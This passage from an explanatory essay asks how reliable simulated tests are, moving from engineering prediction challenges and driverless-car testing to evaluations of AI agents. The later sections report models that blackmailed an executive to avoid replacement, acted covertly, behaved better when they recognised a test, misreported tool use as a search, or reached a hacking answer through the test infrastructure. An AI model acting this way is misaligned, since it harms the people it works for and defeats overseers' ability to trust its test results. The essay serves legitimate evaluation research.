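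Other shots have ignited since, including one led by Los Alamos that Gibson describes in *Collaboration achieves fusion ignition* (2025). Miller cites ignition as support for stewardship, but the researchers achieved it by repeatedly firing the whole experiment, which nobody can do with a warhead.

### Why these cases are a poor sample

Nobody chose these cases at random. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, and laboratories put out press releases after successes.

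Published cases can give a misleading failure rate, because whether a prediction is publicised can depend on how it turned out. Suppose engineers make 1,000 important predictions, of which 980 turn out roughly right and 20 badly wrong. Inquiries describe all 20 failures, and laboratories announce their ten most impressive successes. A reader who collects every published case will find that two-thirds of them are failures, although only 2 per cent of all the predictions failed. If the failures were kept secret, the same reader would find only the ten successes.

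Errors on the safe side are rarely discovered. If the designers of Sleipner A had calculated twice the true force, they would have used too much steel, the base would have floated, and nobody would have investigated. So a collection of accidents can make simulations seem to err mainly in the dangerous direction.

Eardley and colleagues' rough count of surprises in nuclear tests is more useful than any single story because they tried to include the tests that went as expected. But the count covers designers who were testing all the time.

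### Predictions made blind

In a blind prediction exercise, organisers choose a problem, give every team the same data, and keep the experimental result secret until the predictions are in, so teams can't adjust their models to fit it. Because the organisers collect every team's prediction, the failures are counted along with the successes.

Sandia National Laboratories has run three such exercises on how metal tears, called the Sandia Fracture Challenges. In 2012, thirteen teams predicted how a crack would start and spread through a piece of ordinary stainless steel with an unusual arrangement of holes. Their methods ranged from simple engineering formulas to elaborate simulations at several scales, and the organisers found the answers strikingly inconsistent. In the second challenge, fourteen teams predicted how a titanium sheet would break when pulled slowly and when pulled fast. Some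 teams modelled the grips holding the sheet in ways that didn't match the experiment, and some left out the heat that builds up when metal tears quickly. The third challenge, in 2017, used 3D-printed steel with internal cavities, and the twenty-one teams that entered again had mixed success.

In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory put a wind turbine ten metres across into a NASA wind tunnel and asked outside experts to predict its behaviour without seeing the measurements. In the easiest conditions, with a steady wind from straight ahead, the predictions of power ranged from 25 to 175 per cent of the measured value. In strong winds, when the air no longer flowed smoothly over the blades, they ranged from 30 to 275 per cent. Many of the experts used the kind of programs that engineers use to design turbines.

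A turbine in a steady wind and a small piece of steel are both ordinary problems. The thermal challenge described earlier was simpler still, yet its answers differed by a factor of ten. When one team reports that its prediction is accurate to within 10 per cent, but comparable teams' predictions differ several-fold, the 10 per cent probably doesn't account for the choices that made the predictions differ.

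The exercises have their own biases. Teams volunteer, so they may be better than average, or may have less time for the problem than they would on a paid project. Organisers tend to pick problems that look hard enough to be interesting. Each exercise is blind only once, since anyone who works on the problem later can see the answer. Organisers can also set only problems they can test, which leaves out anything specific to a whole warhead or a ten-thousand-year repository.

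Sealed problems can be used to measure how overconfident people are, which accident reports can't. Suppose an organisation gives its analysts twenty sealed problems that resemble parts of its untested system. For each, the analysts give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. About eighteen of the ranges should contain it. If only twelve do, and the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been about twice as wide. The organisation then has good reason to widen the ranges for the untested system by at least as much, because the analysts are unlikely to predict the whole system better than its parts.

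## Can an AI system be trusted if its behaviour is known mainly from simulated tests?

Analysts start from equations for steel when they predict how it will tear, but nobody has comparable equations for a program that drives a car or answers a company's email. Its developers mostly learn how it behaves by running it in simulated settings, such as a computer-generated street or an invented office.

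A simulated test of an AI system uses the real system, just as Sandia's staged crash used a real truck, so most of the doubt is about how closely the simulated surroundings match real ones. Unlike Sandia's engineers, developers can make a thousand exact copies of the system, put each in a different situation, and rerun a test from just before a mistake to see what would have prevented it.

Test results are harder to extend to new situations for a neural network than for a physical structure such as a beam. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, point out that a neural network works through millions of numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training on data. None of them stands for a physical quantity such as stiffness. An engineer who has hung one tonne from a beam can predict what slightly more will do, but a network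 that recognises a panda may call it a gibbon after someone changes a few pixels. Networks also often fail on familiar objects in unusual positions. Regulators of aircraft and reactors rely heavily on how close a new case is to a tested one, but a case that people judge to be close may not be close for a neural network.

Unlike steel, an AI system may also respond to signs that it is being tested, as some car software has done. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official laboratory test, partly from how the steering wheel moved, and turned the exhaust controls fully on. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a neural network can learn similar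 behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

### Testing a driving program

Kalra and Paddock calculated that proving driverless cars have a low death rate through driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles. Developers therefore also test the cars in simulated *scenarios*, which are short pieces of traffic with adjustable details.

Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 20 metres per second when another car pulls into its lane at 15, so the gap between them closes at 5 metres per second. If the software reacts after half a second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car uses up 2.5 metres of the gap before it brakes and another 2.5 while it slows to the other car's speed. It therefore needs a gap of at least 5 metres to avoid a collision. Engineers can find this limit by simulating many different gaps, without knowing how the software works internally.

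Suppose the simulated camera detects the other car 0.3 seconds sooner than a real camera would, so that on the road the car needs a gap of 6.5 metres. It will pass every simulated test with a gap between 5 and 6.5 metres, then crash in the same situation in traffic. More simulated tests won't reveal this, but comparing the simulated camera with a real one will.

Engineers also have to choose the right scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of over 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, which Waymo drew from its own driving data and from a systematic search for relevant situations. To check the coverage, Waymo looked at cases from road testing where a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed. This is a sensible check because the engineers did not choose the cases, but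 it can miss situations too rare to turn up in road testing.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers could easily have simulated this, but only if someone had thought to include a pedestrian under the car.

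Whether a system passes also depends on the standard. Waymo compares its software with a *reference model*, a simulated human driver in the same situation, so the result depends on that model as well as on the car. In one software release, the cars braked earlier and the number of simulated collisions went up. The change also altered when the reference driver began to react, and the software still met Waymo's criteria, so Waymo did no further testing. This is reasonable if an attentive person couldn't have avoided the extra collisions either.

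### The other drivers

Simulating other people is probably the hardest part of simulated testing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how Waymo works out what would have happened if a test driver hadn't taken over. Waymo gives the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulates what the car would have done. It then checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with any of the recorded road users.

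The recorded road users can't respond to the simulated car. If the software brakes where the test driver kept going, the recorded car behind may drive through the simulated one. Waymo therefore has to simulate the driver behind, including how soon that driver would have braked. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts in the paper, 29 happened only in simulation, so much of this safety record depends on assumptions about how people drive.

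*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls models of human behaviour an active area of research. It also says that neither simulation nor driving gives enough information on its own to decide that a car is ready.

People outside the company have trouble with human behaviour as well. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares programs that generate crashes for testing driverless cars. Real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches. In two of the programs, LD-scene and Strive, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating. (The comparison comes from the developers of a third program, CrashSim, which did better.)

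Suppose a driverless car turns across the path of a vehicle that is 40 metres away and travelling at 54 kilometres an hour. If the other driver accelerates gently, at 1 metre per second squared, her vehicle arrives after about 2.5 seconds at 63 kilometres an hour. If she brakes after one second, at 4 metres per second squared, it arrives after 3.5 seconds at 18 kilometres an hour. A driverless car that needs three seconds to get clear will therefore crash if she accelerates but not if she brakes.

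Here the unrealistic test makes the car look more dangerous than it is. Engineers who adjust the software to cope with drivers who speed up may then make it worse at coping with drivers who brake. A simulation whose drivers always brake promptly would instead make a reckless car look safe.

### What regulators ask of a simulated test

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible before using the results to get a driverless vehicle approved. They must verify and validate the tools, work out the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins to allow for it. As with medical devices, riskier uses of a simulation need more evidence.

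The assessment is supposed to define "the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used", which is close to the idea of a tested range. But under the regulation, manufacturers should also choose enough validation scenarios that the tools will perform "in the same manner" outside them. No choice of scenarios can guarantee that. In the camera example, daylight comparisons wouldn't show how much later a real camera picks out a car in fog.

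The manufacturer also justifies the level of accuracy it considers good enough. The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests. The regulation lists many situations for track tests, including a cyclist crossing at 15 kilometres an hour and a pedestrian stepping out near a ball or a shopping bag. The car must also avoid braking hard for something harmless, such as a manhole cover.

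The most useful requirement applies after approval. Manufacturers must report serious accidents without delay and send the authority a yearly report showing that the vehicle's safety on the road is consistent with what they claimed before selling it. Regulators can therefore check the original assessment as a prediction, which they can't do for a waste repository.

These special EU approval rules have also limited the possible harm by letting manufacturers register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that cap for automated valet parking and leaves the requirements for simulation tools unchanged. Valet parking is a sensible place to start because the cars may go no faster than 30 kilometres an hour, so an error in the simulation is less likely to kill anyone.

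The United Nations adopted similar rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their simulation tools meet "strict credibility criteria" and that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human. The proposed text also required them to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

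These rules are further from taking effect than some reporting suggested. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, but one of the two, UN Regulation No. 185, is still legally a draft. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country decides whether and how to adopt. Sidley, a law firm, considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own rules (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

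Sidley also notes that the draft set no numerical standard of performance. Manufacturers instead have to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A numerical standard would be easier to enforce, but nobody knows how to convert a pass rate in simulated scenarios into a crash rate on real roads. With a safety case, manufacturers at least have to explain why simulated results should predict real crashes. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people shouldn't take them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

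### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo offers an unusual chance to compare simulated tests with what happened later. In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at the company published *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*. They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

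| Whom the software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver who set off the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The other driver | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

A program could earn much of the perfect score in the first row just by obeying the law, because people often cause fatal crashes by speeding, driving drunk or running red lights. The second row is a harder test because someone else has already made the mistake. In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

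Overall, the software avoided 84 of the 91 simulated crashes, or 92 per cent. That is close to the 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes that Waymo reports from the road, but the road record also includes crashes that only the software would cause. The simulations couldn't include those because they started with crashes that people had. If the software avoided 92 of every 100 human crashes but caused ten new ones, there would be 18 crashes and the real reduction would be 82 per cent.

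Waymo's road record therefore shows that the cars haven't introduced many serious crashes of their own, which the simulations couldn't show. It also supports the simulations, since Scanlon and colleagues published before Waymo had driven most of those miles. The support is loose because the cars now drive in more cities, the software has changed, and serious injuries are much more common than deaths.

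Waymo researchers produced both sets of results, and outsiders can't rerun the reconstructions without the company's software. Outsiders can check the road record more easily, because companies have to report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, which publishes the reports.

### Agents in invented offices

A *language model* is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. Developers turn it into an *agent* by letting it use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and carry out a task over many steps. To test an agent, researchers set up a realistic task, often with invented files and people, and record what it does.

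Some of these tests measure what the agent can do, and others measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. Researchers have trouble generalising either kind of result to real use.

When tests mismeasure an AI system's ability, the fault is often in the scoring. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reported on an agent that had attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time. Researchers also read samples of the code and found that all of them needed more work before a project could accept them, because of problems such as missing documentation. Newer agents are much more capable, but researchers who rely on automatic scoring can still miss things that matter to users.

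It is hard to know whether a model's tendencies in a simulated test would be the same in a real situation. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests that put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. In one version, the model found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair.

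Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the models few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use. The result shows that the models could behave this way, but not how often they would, because nobody knows how often similar situations arise in real offices.

Anthropic also asked one of its models, Claude Opus 4, to consider whether the situation was real. All the runs were set in the same invented office, but the model used blackmail in 55 per cent of those where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was a test. This large difference doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because something else in a run may have influenced both the model's stated judgement and its decision.

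Simulated environments can also be less separate from the real world than their designers think. In an early case from 2024, the target of a hacking exercise at OpenAI failed to start, and the model got the answer through the testing infrastructure instead. The model didn't reach anyone outside. But if an agent's tools can reach real systems, a mistake in setting up the test can do real damage, so the people running it have to take the same precautions as in a live trial.

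### When a model recognises a test

Researchers call this problem *evaluation awareness*. The term means that a model can tell tests from real use, not that it is conscious, and it applies whether or not this ability changes what the model does.

By 2025, models could already tell tests from real use fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people.

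A simple formula shows why this matters. Let a be the share of runs that the model treats as tests, x its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and y its rate in the others. The researchers then see:

observed rate = a × x + (1 − a) × y

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of the runs it treats as tests and 5 per cent of the rest. If it treats 80 per cent of the researchers' runs as tests, they will see a rate of about 1.1 per cent. If it treats only 5 per cent of real situations as tests, the rate in use will be about 4.8 per cent. Repeating the same tests would make the researchers' estimate more precise, but it would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

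If developers retrain the model and then see fewer failures, the training may have reduced y, as they wanted, or it may have increased a, which makes the results look better without making the model any safer.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, encountered this problem with OpenAI in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a set of rules against deception before acting, then counted *covert actions*, such as hiding relevant information, in a wide range of tests. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

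But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this written reasoning, a model acted covertly less often if the reasoning mentioned being tested and more often if it denied this. They couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose the training changed only how often o3 treated a run as a test, and that o3 never acted covertly when it did so. For the rate of covert action to fall from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, o3 would have had to treat at least 97 per cent of the runs as tests. That is possible, since a model may respond to signs of a test without writing anything about them, but it would be an extreme case.

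One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, much as the researchers in West Virginia took the cars out on the road. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described tests built from real conversations with users, with personal details removed. They removed the last reply from each conversation and had a new model write its own. The models mentioned being in a test about as rarely as they did in real use. The researchers also found that the method could have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web-search tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

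This is good evidence that such tests can predict everyday behaviour. They are less suited to long tasks, because the recorded world can't respond to the new model's actions, just as the recorded car couldn't brake for Waymo's simulated one. They also can't include a situation that no user has yet put a model in.

### Is opacity really the problem?

Since tests leave these gaps, developers would like to understand why a model behaves as it does. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people can learn from a neural network without following its inner workings. She argues that the usual obstacle to learning from a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it represents.

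She compares two image-recognition networks. One distinguishes harmless moles from skin cancer. Doctors already know a lot about how cancer changes the way skin looks, so the network's success fits existing evidence. The other network supposedly detected people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The two networks are equally opaque, but little independent evidence connects faces to orientation, and the second network may have picked up on grooming or the style of the photographs.

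Sullivan was writing about models that scientists use to study the world, but her idea also applies to tests of AI agents. In these tests, the missing link is between the invented office and a real one. Explaining every weight in the AI model wouldn't by itself show that the two offices were similar.

But the case of the moles also shows why opacity matters. In 2019 German dermatologists tested a commercial network on photographs of harmless moles. It wrongly classed about 16 per cent of them as cancer, and about 54 per cent when doctors had marked the surrounding skin with surgical ink. Cancer does change how a mole looks, but this network was also responding to the ink. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have objected to Sullivan on similar grounds, arguing that some kinds of understanding require understanding the network itself.

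Durán's reliabilism offers another way to trust an opaque model. Buijsman and Durán think it can apply to machine learning, but admit that it doesn't identify the range of cases in which a model is reliable.

Buijsman and Durán give the example of a neural network that imitates part of a climate model. It was very accurate on familiar conditions but couldn't handle seas more than 4 degrees warmer than those in its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh says this happened because the network doesn't represent the physical processes involved. By contrast, AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who attribute this to a nearly complete library of basic protein shapes, which leaves few truly new cases. AlphaFold 2 can also predict the folded shape of a haemoglobin chain that wouldn't hold together in nature without another molecule,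 which suggests that it has learned the results of folding and not the process.

An everyday request to an AI assistant is probably closer to the AlphaFold case, because training data contain millions of similar requests. The case of an agent with unusual power over a company's systems is closer to that of the warmer sea.

### Looking inside the network

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what the weights in a neural network do. If they succeed, they should be able to predict what the network will do in a situation nobody has tried.

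Researchers have convincingly explained how some very small networks work. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one network did a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after 112. The network turned each number into an angle and added the angles. The researchers correctly predicted the effect of removing parts of the calculation. But another group soon found that networks trained on the same task can learn a different method, so understanding one network doesn't guarantee understanding another.

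Results for large models are patchier. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers found that one of the company's models, when writing a rhyming couplet, picked a possible final word before starting the second line. When they suppressed the internal activity for one such word, "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. Understanding a system should make it possible to answer what-if questions about changes like this. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

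In the same month, Anthropic ran something like a blind prediction exercise. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who didn't know the goal, to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This suggests that looking beyond a model's behaviour helps, but the successful teams could also search its training data, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone. Anthropic had also planted the goal deliberately, and one that arose by accident might be harder to recognise.

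A test at Google DeepMind is less encouraging. Researchers tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity, using either a simple statistical detector or one built from features that people could interpret. The simple detector still worked well on new kinds of requests, but the interpretable one did worse, so using the more understandable method did not make the researchers better at predicting new cases.

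Interpretability may be more useful for dealing with evaluation awareness itself. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that it had found activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with recognising tests. When researchers suppressed some of this activity, the model misbehaved more often in tests. If suppression makes the model act as it would in use, developers get an estimate of y, the rate they most want to know. But they would have to check that estimate against real use, because suppressing the activity may also have other effects on the model.

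### What optimists and sceptics disagree about

Optimists can point out that AI developers get experience much faster than reactor engineers. If a popular assistant handles a million conversations a day and reliable checks find no serious failure, then after three days the rule for clean runs puts the failure rate below about one in a million. Developers can also release a model to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Waymo expanded in a similar way, starting with trained drivers behind the wheel and adding cities gradually. Its road record has so far supported its simulations.

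A sceptic would answer that the clean run is evidence only about conversations like those three million. Suppose one conversation in ten million gives a model a real opportunity to do serious harm. There would be a 74 per cent chance that none of the three million did, in which case the model's good behaviour in them is no evidence of how it would act if given that opportunity. To find out, developers would have to stage the opportunity in a simulation, where a capable model is most likely to recognise the test. Developers also replace their models every few months, so they can't build up the long experience with similar designs that Downer credits for safe flying.

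Both sides are right about different failures. Developers can learn about common failures from tests built on real conversations, from early users, and from checks after release. They could also, as the EU asks of carmakers, write down before release how often they expect each kind of failure and publish the count afterwards. A run of accurate forecasts would be good evidence that their tests predict behaviour in everyday use. It would be much weaker evidence about failures that occur once in ten million conversations, because a forecast of no such failures would usually come true whether or not the developers understood their model.
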